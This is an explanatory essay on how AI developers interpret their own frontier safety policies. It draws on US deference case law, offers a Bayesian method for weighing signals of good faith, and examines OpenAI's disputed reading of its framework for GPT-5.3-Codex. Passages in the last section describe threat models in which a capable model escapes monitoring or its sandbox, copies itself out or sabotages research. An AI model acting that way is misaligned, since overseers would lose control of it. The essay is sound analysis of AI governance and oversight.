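# Judging AI developers' interpretations of their own safety policies

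## What is a frontier safety policy, and why does its author interpret it?

A frontier safety policy, or safety policy for short, is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models and what protections it will have in place before releasing a model that has them. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models.) METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers have one.

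The three oldest frontier safety policies are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They began as voluntary promises. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an explainer by the AI policy research institute GovAI.

Under all three, the company that wrote the policy also interprets it when a new model is ready. So when a developer announces that a release complied with its policy, it is making a claim about what the policy means as well as about the model. Whether to accept that interpretation is a separate question from whether the policy is good or the model is safe.

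### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest policy to follow step by step, because its core is a table. Each row lists a capability threshold (a level of ability at which stronger rules apply), the harm OpenAI fears, and the safeguards it must then have in place.

For example, a model reaches the level OpenAI calls High for biological and chemical weapons if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice could get anyway, which OpenAI defines as unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The harm OpenAI has in mind is more frequent terror attacks by non-state groups. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it from theft with security controls that meet its High standard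 and, "before external deployment", have safeguards against misuse that meet the same standard.

OpenAI first runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might get around the refusals, and it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do for an attacker.

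The scores then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the group can first ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as trials with human experts or in a wet lab.

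If the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report. It describes the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release.

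Developers now make such determinations routinely, and some have large consequences. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Google follows a similar sequence but uses its own terms. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes assessments of one model for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

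### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision. It can do so without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review Leadership's decisions and reverse them where necessary.

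Anthropic periodically writes a risk report, in which it argues how much danger its models pose overall. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the report is adequate and on the development or release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

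Anthropic is also the only one of the three to give someone general responsibility for interpreting its policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". OpenAI comes closest, with a narrower rule that the Safety Advisory Group settles any doubt about whether the framework covers a particular model.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is the hardest to see from outside. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a threshold is released to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google does not name that function or its members, and its description of its governance structure is one short paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whose interpretation of the policy a release depends on. Darth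 Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian technology news item, reported that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move in September from DeepMind to the Google division that handles public policy and government relations. That would change who the people supplying the evidence report to, but it would still be unclear who makes the final decision.

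### Interpreting, determining, revising, breaking

Arguments about safety policies often mix up four acts. Suppose a company called Larch has a one-sentence policy: it will not deploy a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon until it has robust safeguards.

Larch *interprets* the policy when it lends a new model to forty hospital researchers for a month and concludes that the word "deploy" does not cover a closed trial. People can dispute this conclusion even if they agree about the model.

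A developer makes a *determination* when it gives thirty students harmless stand-in laboratory tasks, lets half use the model and half use only a search engine, sees no difference between the groups, and finds that the model is below the threshold. A critic would have to challenge the experiment, perhaps for its small sample, but would not have to dispute the developer's reading of the policy.

The developer *revises* the policy when it replaces "deploy" with "release to the general public" and publishes the new version. The policy plainly allows closed trials from that day on, but the old wording still applies to the trial the developer ran last spring.

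On any honest reading of the sentence, the developer *breaks* the policy when it finds that a model gives novices substantial help and then puts the model in a public app before anyone has built the safeguards.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, and the review is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy specified in the policy, without amending it, although the wording "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". Anthropic listed both as cases where it fell short of the full letter of the policy. It described both passages as ambiguous, judged the risk minimal, and rewrote the passages. Depending on how ambiguous the old text was, each case was either a small breach followed by a convenient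 amendment or a reasonable judgment call that the company later wrote into the policy.

Interpretation and determination are also hard to separate, mostly when a model comes close to a threshold. The threshold's exact location hardly matters for a weak model, but whether a strong model has crossed it may depend on what the threshold means. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

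Since a developer's reading has to fit the text in force at the time, the dates matter. These are the published versions known as of early December 2026:

| Policy | Versions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
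| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023), 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was writing a new version, but the company's announcement about Astra two weeks later still pointed readers to the April 2025 framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

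### Where the text leaves room

Much of the room for interpretation comes from standards that name a goal without a measure, and "sufficiently minimize" is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. Yet when OpenAI explains the phrase for misuse, it asks whether its safeguards have "sufficiently addressed" every plausible known route to severe harm, which repeats "sufficiently" without defining it. OpenAI then describes safeguards such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and limiting access to trusted users, but tells readers to treat these as illustrations rather than a definitive checklist. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the safeguards sections set no level of assurance and so commit the company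 to little. That is largely right about misuse but less fair to the security half of the biological row, where OpenAI lists practices it "will require", including multi-factor authentication and regular outside audits, though some of the others are as general as "layered security".

The other two developers rely on similar words. Google asks whether risk is at an "acceptable level" and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It recommends a specific security level for models past each of its main thresholds, but will also accept a lower one that it "otherwise" assesses as adequate, for instance because it matches the security around comparable models. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks for a "strong argument" that risks are low, and acknowledges that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different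 from another's.

It can also be unclear whether a policy's conditions are cumulative. In the safeguards column of its policy, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model itself acting contrary to what people intend, for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. In the harms column, OpenAI describes the danger of a model escaping its controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Only the harms column includes this second condition, so High cyber ability might trigger the duty on its own or only when the model also has long-range autonomy. The 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model depended on which reading was correct.

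The words that set a policy's scope matter as much as its standards, because they determine whether the rules apply. OpenAI's general rule is that a High model must have adequate safeguards before it is "deployed". Elsewhere in the framework, the company writes of agents "deployed only internally", so the word can cover use by its own staff. The biological row, however, requires misuse safeguards only before *external* deployment. If every employee used such a model without those safeguards for a year before launch, OpenAI would satisfy the row but arguably not the general rule. The natural solution is to let the specific row govern, but OpenAI has not written that down. The framework also leaves unclear which models it covers, because it applies to "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release externally but gives two examples instead of defining "frontier".

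Google's version has a helpful glossary that separates external from internal deployment and identifies "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research. But it defines a frontier model as one whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", so someone at Google still has to decide how close a model's capabilities must be to qualify.

### The author as reader

A developer that interprets its own safety policy has a conflict of interest. It wrote the text, decides what the text means, and benefits if its reading allows the model to be released. A strict reading takes more time and computing power and may lose it customers, while a lenient one has little downside for it unless something goes wrong or somebody notices. Even sincere people can settle on the reading that suits them when the wording is vague. The developers know about this pressure. Anthropic writes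 that safety work can run against "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and Google describes its judgment of acceptable risk as "balancing safety with innovation".

Still, the developer may be the best-informed reader of its policy, because it knows what the drafters meant. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold about compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. These are very different tests, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic replied that it meant the pace of capabilities, and changed the text to make that clear. It could answer with more authority than any outsider, but outsiders could not check its answer against the drafters' notes.

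The developer also has evidence that outsiders lack. It can test versions of a model that it would never release, and it sees details of possible attacks that would be dangerous to publish. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, while the public gets a redacted version. An outside reader who disagrees with the company about whether a safeguard is adequate may simply know less about it.

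Anthropic thinks that in the long run, third parties should probably determine which safety arguments are adequate. For now, it is experimenting with external review of its risk reports because, it writes, there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for the job.

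## What tests exist for judging someone's reading of their own rules?

American courts have worked on a version of this question for about eighty years. When people dispute what a federal regulation means, judges have had to decide how much weight to give the view of the agency that wrote it.

These disputes can be about everyday things. Airport security rules in the United States require passengers to carry liquids and gels in small containers inside a clear plastic bag, but the wording doesn't settle whether a jar of truffle pâté has to go in the bag. The agency knows what danger it had in mind when it wrote the rule, but it also has to defend whatever its staff did at the checkpoint.

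Three Supreme Court decisions contain most of the tests that judges use. The justices wrote these tests to settle lawsuits against employers and government departments, so they have no legal force over how an AI developer reads its own voluntary policy. But an outsider assessing the developer's reading has much the same problem as a judge, because the developer wrote the policy and is well informed but self-interested.

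### Three decisions about authors and their rules

The oldest test comes from the Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Seven employees of a packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, spent about half their nights in the company's fire hall in case an alarm went off. They slept, played pool and listened to the radio there, and they wanted overtime pay for that time. The Administrator of the Wage and Hour Division, the federal official who enforced the overtime law, had published a bulletin about waiting time. He told the Court that the men's sleeping and eating hours should not count as work but the rest should.

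Congress had not told judges what weight to give the Administrator's opinion. In *Skidmore*, the Court decided that the opinion did not bind judges, but that they should take it seriously because he had seen far more of these cases than any judge. Its weight would depend on how persuasive it was, judged by how thoroughly he had considered the question, whether his reasoning was valid, and whether his view was consistent with what he said earlier and later. The Administrator was interpreting a law that Congress had written, but judges also use the *Skidmore* factors for agencies' readings of their own rules when no stronger form of deference applies.

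The stronger form appeared a year later in *Bowles v. Seminole Rock*, a wartime price-control case, and is now named after the Supreme Court's *Auer v. Robbins* (1997). Under *Auer* deference, a judge must accept an agency's reading of its own regulation, even if the judge thinks another reading is better, unless the agency's reading is "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation".

The dispute in *Auer* was about police pay in St. Louis. Under a Labor Department regulation, officers could not claim overtime if their salary was not "subject to" cuts for the quality or quantity of their work. The police manual listed 58 offences with their penalties, some of which were pay cuts, but on the established facts the department had cut only one sergeant's pay, in unusual circumstances. The Secretary of Labor thought the manual alone did not make every officer's pay "subject to" cuts,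 because the phrase required an actual practice of cutting pay or a policy that made cuts significantly likely. The justices looked up "subject to" in two dictionaries, found that it could have this meaning, and unanimously accepted the Secretary's view.

The officers objected that the Secretary had put his interpretation in a legal brief. The Court answered that the interpretation was not a post hoc rationalisation, meaning a reason produced after a decision to justify it. The Secretary was not a party to the case, had no past action of his own to defend, and gave his view at the Court's request. An AI developer explaining why its latest release complied with its policy is usually defending its own action.

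In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), five of the Supreme Court's nine justices kept *Auer* deference but narrowed it greatly. The Department of Veterans Affairs had refused James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder in the 1980s. It granted them after he asked it to reopen the case in 2006, but only from that year. Its own rule allowed it to backdate benefits if it found "relevant" service records that it had not considered. Kisor produced two records it had not considered, which confirmed that he had been in combat. The department replied that they were not relevant, because it had turned him down for lack of a diagnosis and had never disputed the combat. An appeals court thought both readings of "relevant" were reasonable, so it ruled for the department.

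The justices told the appeals court to try again and listed what a judge must check before deferring. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *What Kisor Means for the Future of Auer Deference* breaks the list into five steps:

1. The rule must be genuinely ambiguous. A judge has to work through its text, structure, history and purpose first, and if these give an answer, the agency's preference is irrelevant.
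2. The agency's reading must be one that the ambiguous words can reasonably bear.
3. The reading must be the agency's official position. A speech by a mid-level official doesn't qualify.
4. The question must call on the agency's expertise. Security officials know what a hijacker could do with a pâté jar, but they have no special insight into the award of lawyers' fees.
5. The reading must reflect "fair and considered judgment". Judges should not defer to a position that is merely convenient for a lawsuit, to a post hoc rationalisation, or to a new reading that unfairly surprises people who relied on the old one.

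In Kisor v. Wilkie, the Department of Veterans Affairs had trouble showing that its reading of its rule was an official position. The members of its appeals board, about 100 in all, acted alone and issued roughly 80,000 decisions a year, none of which set a precedent. The government's own lawyer questioned whether any one decision represented the department's considered judgment.

The justices disagreed about how much deference was left. Chief Justice Roberts, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the cases that pass all these checks are largely those where a judge should find the agency persuasive anyway. Justice Gorsuch, who wanted to abolish *Auer* deference, called the new version a "paper tiger". In 2024 the Court ended a separate doctrine, under which judges deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous *statutes*, but it did not overrule *Kisor*.

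### Why trust the author?

"Want to know what a rule means? Ask its author," wrote Justice Kagan in a part of *Kisor* that only four justices joined. *Seminole Rock's Domain* (Stephenson and Pogoriler, 2011) separates two arguments that are often made together. An agency might deserve deference because it remembers what it meant, as Kagan's line suggests, or because it understands the subject.

If an agency first announces a reading ten years after writing the rule, or has already announced a different one, it probably isn't reporting what the drafters had in mind. They may never have thought about the question. Gorsuch made the same point about staff turnover, comparing deference to the agency's current view to asking whoever now uses a computer what an old e-mail sent from it meant. The agency's expertise, however, doesn't fade with time in the same way, and may grow as the agency gains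 experience with the rule.

Both reasons apply to AI developers, but to different questions. When Anthropic explained what it had meant by compressing two years of AI progress into one, the text was at most a few months old, so the company's memory was strong evidence of what it meant. OpenAI's framework was seventeen months old by the time of the Astra announcement. OpenAI's staff may now remember the drafting less well, but they know much more about what such models can do. That knowledge helps them judge whether a safeguard would stop an attacker, but doesn't help them much in deciding whether "deployed" includes use by employees, a question any careful reader of English can consider.

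### Why the author might prefer a vague rule

In 1996, the legal scholar John Manning made the best-known argument against deferring to an author's reading of its own rules. If Congress passes a vague law, somebody else fills in the gaps, so Congress loses some control. But an agency that writes a vague regulation can fill in the gaps itself if judges defer to it. Manning argued that the agency therefore writes "secure in the knowledge that it can insist upon an unobvious interpretation" (quoted in Walters, *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*). According to another law review article, *Constitutional Self-Interpretation*, the doctrine of deference went largely undisturbed for half a century until Manning attacked it.

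Walters illustrates the worry with a federal rule from 2000 that let schools provide separate toilets for each sex but did not mention transgender pupils. Years later the Education Department interpreted the rule as requiring schools to treat these pupils according to their gender identity, and an appeals court deferred to that interpretation. If the department had answered the question in 2000, either way, it would have had much less freedom to choose an interpretation later. The omission had this effect even if it was unintentional.

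Defenders of deference reply that agencies have stronger reasons to be clear. Agencies want people to obey their rules, and clear rules are easier to obey. Businesses press them for precision so that they know what they can do. A vague rule is also easier for the next administration to reinterpret. Kagan added that there was "scarcely an anecdote" of an agency writing vaguely to exploit *Auer*.

Walters tested Manning's prediction on the texts of federal rules issued between 1982 and 2016. *Auer* was decided near the middle of that period. The rules did not become measurably vaguer in response to *Auer*, and by one measure they became more specific. This is good evidence that agencies don't write vaguely to gain deference later. It doesn't address Gorsuch's narrower point that a vague rule increases its author's power whatever the author intended.

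The finding is also less reassuring about AI developers than about agencies. A factory owner who might be fined under a vague regulation will press the agency for a precise one. But an AI developer writes the safety policy that restrains it, so it may be happy with loose wording. Agency officials also have to consider that their opponents may take over the rules after the next election, which a company's leaders don't expect. Some of the vagueness may be innocent, since a developer may write "sufficiently minimize" because it doesn't know how to quantify the remaining risk, but the developer still gets to decide later what "sufficiently" meant.

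### Ambiguity against the drafter

In contract law, if a term has two reasonable meanings, judges generally prefer the one that is worse for the party who wrote it. Suppose a home insurance policy excludes damage from "flooding", and a burst pipe fills the kitchen with water. If "flooding" could mean either an overflowing river or any large amount of water indoors, the insurer pays, because it could have chosen a clearer word and the homeowner had no chance to edit the policy. Judges usually apply this rule only after other evidence of what the parties meant has failed to settle the question.

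The police officers in *Auer* made a related argument. Judges at the time read exemptions from the overtime law narrowly, against employers, and the officers wanted the Secretary of Labor to read his regulation the same way. The Supreme Court refused because the Secretary could write the regulation as broadly as he liked, within the limits of the statute, so forcing him to read it narrowly made little sense. Courts thus don't hold an agency's control over the wording against it, as they do with an insurer.

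The difference that matters here is what the author stands to gain. The Labor Department would not have collected any overtime under either reading of "subject to", whereas the insurer avoids paying for a kitchen. A developer whose reading lets it release a model is much closer to the insurer. The public hasn't signed a contract with the developer, but the rule is still a sensible tie-breaker. Larch, the imaginary company, lent its model to forty hospital researchers and decided that this was not deployment. If the text, its history and its purpose leave the question open, outsiders should treat the trial as deployment.

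They should not conclude that Larch was being dishonest. Reading a text against its drafter determines who bears the consequences of bad drafting, and Larch's staff may have sincerely believed all along that closed trials were exempt. To know whether they did, an outsider needs evidence of what the staff believed.

### Five signals

Most of the evidence that an outsider can hope to find falls under five headings. The courts have a version of some of them.

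| Signal | What an outsider looks for | Nearest legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across versions | Does the reading match the developer's earlier texts and statements? | *Skidmore* on earlier and later statements; *Kisor* on unfair surprise |
| Timing | Did the developer publish the reading before it needed it for a release? | *Auer* and *Kisor* on post hoc rationalisation |
| Reasons that can be checked | Does the developer give an argument and evidence that others can test? | *Skidmore* on thoroughness and valid reasoning; *Kisor* on expertise |
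| Cost to the developer | Does the reading delay a release or demand more safeguards? | *Kisor* on convenient litigating positions, in reverse; the contract rule |
| Independent input | Did anyone without a stake in the release help shape or test the reading? | None, because the judge plays this part |

The table omits two of the conditions in *Kisor* because an outsider should check them before looking at any signal. One is that the rule must be genuinely ambiguous. If Larch had promised not to give the model to "anyone outside the company", the promise would have covered the forty researchers, however carefully Larch reasoned about it. The Supreme Court feared that without this condition, an agency might create a new regulation "under the guise of interpreting" an old one, and a developer could do the same with its policy.

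The other test is whether the reading is the company's own. An engineer's post on social media isn't Larch's position. This is easier to check at Anthropic, which has a designated interpreter, than at Google, where outsiders can only go by what the company publishes.

The legal tests also show why applying a signal takes some judgment. Judges "only rarely" defer to a reading that conflicts with an earlier one, but they don't treat every change as bad faith. A developer may change its reading because it found a mistake, and a reading that first appears on the day of a release may answer a question nobody had asked before. The Secretary of Labor's reading in *Auer* was also new, and the justices accepted it because they saw no motive for inventing it.

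### Where the analogy fails

Judges deferred to agencies for reasons that don't apply to companies. In Kagan's account, they presumed that when Congress gives an agency power to write rules, it also wants the agency to settle what those rules mean. The agency also answers to the President, who answers to the voters. No elected official gave OpenAI the power to decide what its Preparedness Framework means. OpenAI has that power because it wrote the document. So there is no basis here for the strong deference of *Auer*, but the *Skidmore* test, under which judges consider only whether a reading is persuasive, works well for companies.

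Agencies also work under procedures that developers mostly lack. To adopt or change a binding regulation, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, let the public comment, and consider the comments. Walters cites a study of ten agencies in which the average time this took ranged from 244 to 761 days. A developer can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, although laws such as California's SB 53 now attach some duties to published frameworks. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between late February and early July 2026.

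One possible justification for deferring to an agency's reading of its own regulation, listed in Herz's *Dilution of Auer Deference*, is that the agency could rewrite the regulation anyway, so a judge who rejects a strained reading only delays the same result. For an AI developer, that delay is short. If a disputed reading really is what the policy was supposed to mean, the company can write it into the text within weeks, and everyone can compare the old wording with the new. A developer that relies on a strained reading for months without amending the policy saves little work and mainly avoids a visible change.

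The biggest difference is that a judge can overrule an agency's reading after hearing the other side and examining the record behind the decision. The Supreme Court described reasonableness as "a requirement an agency can fail". An outsider who rejects a developer's reading usually can't make the company act differently, and must often judge from documents the company chose to publish. The question is also slightly different, because judges decide which reading should govern the case, whereas an outsider judging credibility wants to know whether the developer would have read its policy the same way if that reading had been bad for business. A developer may sincerely misread its policy, or reach the correct reading out of self-interest.

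### How much a signal is worth

A signal is useful only if it appears more often with good-faith readings than with self-serving ones, so the length of a developer's defence is a poor signal. A developer may write twenty pages because it honestly believes its reading, or because it wants to save a launch date and has lawyers to help.

In an illustrative set of 100 disputed readings, 50 are in good faith and 50 are self-serving. An outsider who knows nothing else about a reading should give it a 50% chance of being in good faith. Suppose a signal, such as publication well before the release, is present in 60% of the good-faith readings and 20% of the self-serving ones. Then 30 good-faith readings and 10 self-serving ones have the signal, so a reading with it has a 30 in 40, or 75%, chance of being in good faith.

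The general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is easiest to write in odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (frequency in good-faith cases ÷ frequency in self-serving cases)

Here the odds start at 1 to 1, and the signal multiplies them by 60 ÷ 20 = 3, giving odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If both frequencies had been 60%, the multiplier would have been 1 and the signal would have been useless, however impressive it looked. Of the 60 readings without the signal, only 20 are in good faith, so an outsider who looks for it and doesn't find it should also adjust their estimate of good faith, from 50% to 33%.

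A second signal of equal strength multiplies the odds of good faith by 3 again, to 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. In the imaginary sample, 18 of the 30 good-faith readings and 2 of the 10 self-serving ones have it. But this works only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that a good-faith reading with the first signal is no more or less likely than other good-faith readings to have the second, and the same is true of self-serving readings. If the second signal always accompanies the first, all 40 readings have both, and the chance of good faith stays at 75%.

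Real signals will often partly overlap. Suppose an outsider has 30 good-faith readings and 10 self-serving ones that all show the first signal, and the second signal is present in 80% of the good-faith readings and 60% of the self-serving ones. That leaves 24 good-faith readings and 6 self-serving ones, so the outsider's confidence that a reading is in good faith rises only from 75% to 80%. Consistency and timing can overlap like this, because a reading that a developer published a year before a release will be both early and consistent with something it said earlier. Outside review adds less when the reviewer sees only the company's summary of the evidence than when the reviewer sees the tests. An outsider who counted consistency, timing and outside review as independent, full-strength signals would be far too confident.

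The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks only 20% of such readings are in good faith, perhaps because the release was worth billions, should move to about 43% after the first signal. Two outsiders can therefore agree on how strong a signal is and still disagree about the developer, in which case they would do better to argue about their starting estimates than about the signal.

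### When developers know what outsiders look for

These calculations assume that the frequencies stay fixed, but they may change because developers can also read about the signals. Once outsiders reward early publication, a developer with a self-serving reading has a reason to publish early. If the signal's frequency in self-serving cases rises from 20% to 50%, while its frequency in good-faith cases stays at 60%, seeing the signal raises an outsider's estimate of the probability of good faith from 50% to only 55%.

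A signal becomes unreliable faster when developers can fake it easily. Larch could announce today that it will interpret "deploy" in light of all the circumstances, and almost anything it did next year would then be consistent with its earlier public statement. It could also hire a consultant who has never disagreed with a client and call the result an external review. A reading that keeps Larch's best model off the market for three months is much harder to fake, because Larch would have to actually withhold the model.

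A signal that is easy to give can still be informative when it is missing. Suppose that publishing an interpretation in advance becomes so routine that developers do it for 96% of good-faith readings and 60% of self-serving ones. If an outsider starts out 50% confident that a reading is in good faith, learning that it was published in advance raises that confidence only to about 62%. Learning that it wasn't should lower it to about 9%, because hardly any developer acting in good faith would skip such an easy step.

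A developer's interpretation can still be useful if it was published to impress outsiders. Kagan argued in *Kisor* that the limits on deference give agencies "a strong incentive to circulate" their interpretations "early and widely". An agency that does so merely to win a future case has still told people how it reads the rule. Similarly, if Larch writes down in January exactly which trials count as deployment, purely to look trustworthy, outsiders learn little about its motives, but they get a definite statement that Larch will find awkward to contradict when it has a model ready in June.

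## Was OpenAI's reading of its policy for GPT-5.3-Codex credible?

In February 2026, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.3-Codex, but its safety policy seemed to require protections that the company had not finished building. OpenAI decided that the policy did not require them for this model, and said that the policy's wording had been ambiguous.

GPT-5.3-Codex writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI released it on 5 February with a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes about a particular model. OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity, a first for the company, because it had passed all of OpenAI's cyber tests and the company could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported the same day that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it "our first model that hits 'high' for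 cybersecurity".

At that level, the Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and OpenAI described its own at length. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and accounts, and set up identity checks for people who often use the riskier abilities. The framework also lists safeguards against misalignment for when OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale inside the company, but OpenAI did not claim to have any that met this standard.

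Instead, OpenAI added a note to the card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework could give the impression that any High cyber model used internally needed these safeguards. It said the "intended meaning" was that they are needed only when a model has both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

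The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

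Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, also rejected OpenAI's claim that the criteria were ambiguous. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me", he wrote. He thought the company was making the claim to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework. A spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

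OpenAI's defence therefore depends on both its interpretation of the policy and its determination about the model being right. It interpreted the safeguards as necessary only for models with long-range autonomy, and it determined that GPT-5.3-Codex was not such a model.

### What OpenAI wrote in 2025

The disputed words are in the cybersecurity row of the framework's main table, where OpenAI describes two harms. The first is that attackers could use a model rated High to automate and scale up their attacks. The second is that a model could get past OpenAI's own controls, such as monitoring or its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), and leave the company unable to track or reduce any other risk. The description of this second harm begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but the matching entry in the safeguards column, "Require safeguards meeting High standard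 against misalignment", doesn't mention autonomy.

Long-range autonomy also appears in a second table, which covers abilities that OpenAI is still researching and does not yet treat as full risk categories. If a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any of the main categories, OpenAI's "potential response" is to 'require a "misalignment" safeguards report'. Staff write a safeguards report once a model has crossed a threshold, and this one would cover harm by the model itself.

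### The case for OpenAI's reading

The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a particular harm. In the cyber row, misuse safeguards seem to address human attackers, while misalignment safeguards seem to address a model that escapes its controls. OpenAI describes the second harm as arising only in conjunction with long-range autonomy. If a model lacks that ability, the misalignment safeguards have no such harm to reduce.

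OpenAI's procedure supports this, because staff choose each safeguard to block a plausible route to the harm. If they find no plausible way for a model to escape, they have no route to block.

The reading also makes sense as a safety measure. OpenAI argued in the system card that hacking skill removes one obstacle to a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research, but that the model would also need other abilities. For example, a model that can break into a server but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to escape. The research table is consistent with this view, since it expressly makes both High capability and long-range autonomy conditions for requiring a misalignment report.

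Finally, the condition OpenAI relied on in February 2026 was already in its published framework. The phrase "in conjunction with" had been there since April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at High in cybersecurity.

### The case for the critics' reading

The safeguards column does include explicit conditions. Misuse safeguards are "for external deployment", and misalignment safeguards are "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI could have added "of models with long-range autonomy" in the same place but did not.

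The harms column gives the reason for a safeguard, not the conditions under which it applies. Suppose a warehouse's table of safety rules has an entry for a solvent. Under "danger", it reads "in combination with a heat source, the vapour could ignite", and under "required", it reads "sprinklers wherever more than 100 litres are stored". A manager who stores 500 litres in an unheated room must still have sprinklers, because the quantity alone triggers the rule. The sprinklers are there partly in case somebody brings in a heater without telling anyone.

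OpenAI's reading also makes the two tables partly redundant. If the cyber row applied only to models with long-range autonomy, the research table would already list a misalignment report for the same models. OpenAI could answer that the research table lists the report only as a "potential" response, while the cyber row requires it. But the critics' reading better explains why OpenAI put a misalignment entry in the cyber row and not in the biological one, since a model that is good at hacking is unusually well equipped to defeat the controls on it.

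The best evidence for the critics is in an appendix to the framework. It lists five claims, one or more of which can suffice to show that OpenAI's misalignment safeguards are good enough. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", meaning that the model cannot autonomously carry out tasks, including causing the severe harm. OpenAI suggests supporting this claim with long-range autonomy evaluations showing that the model "cannot act autonomously as described in the threat model".

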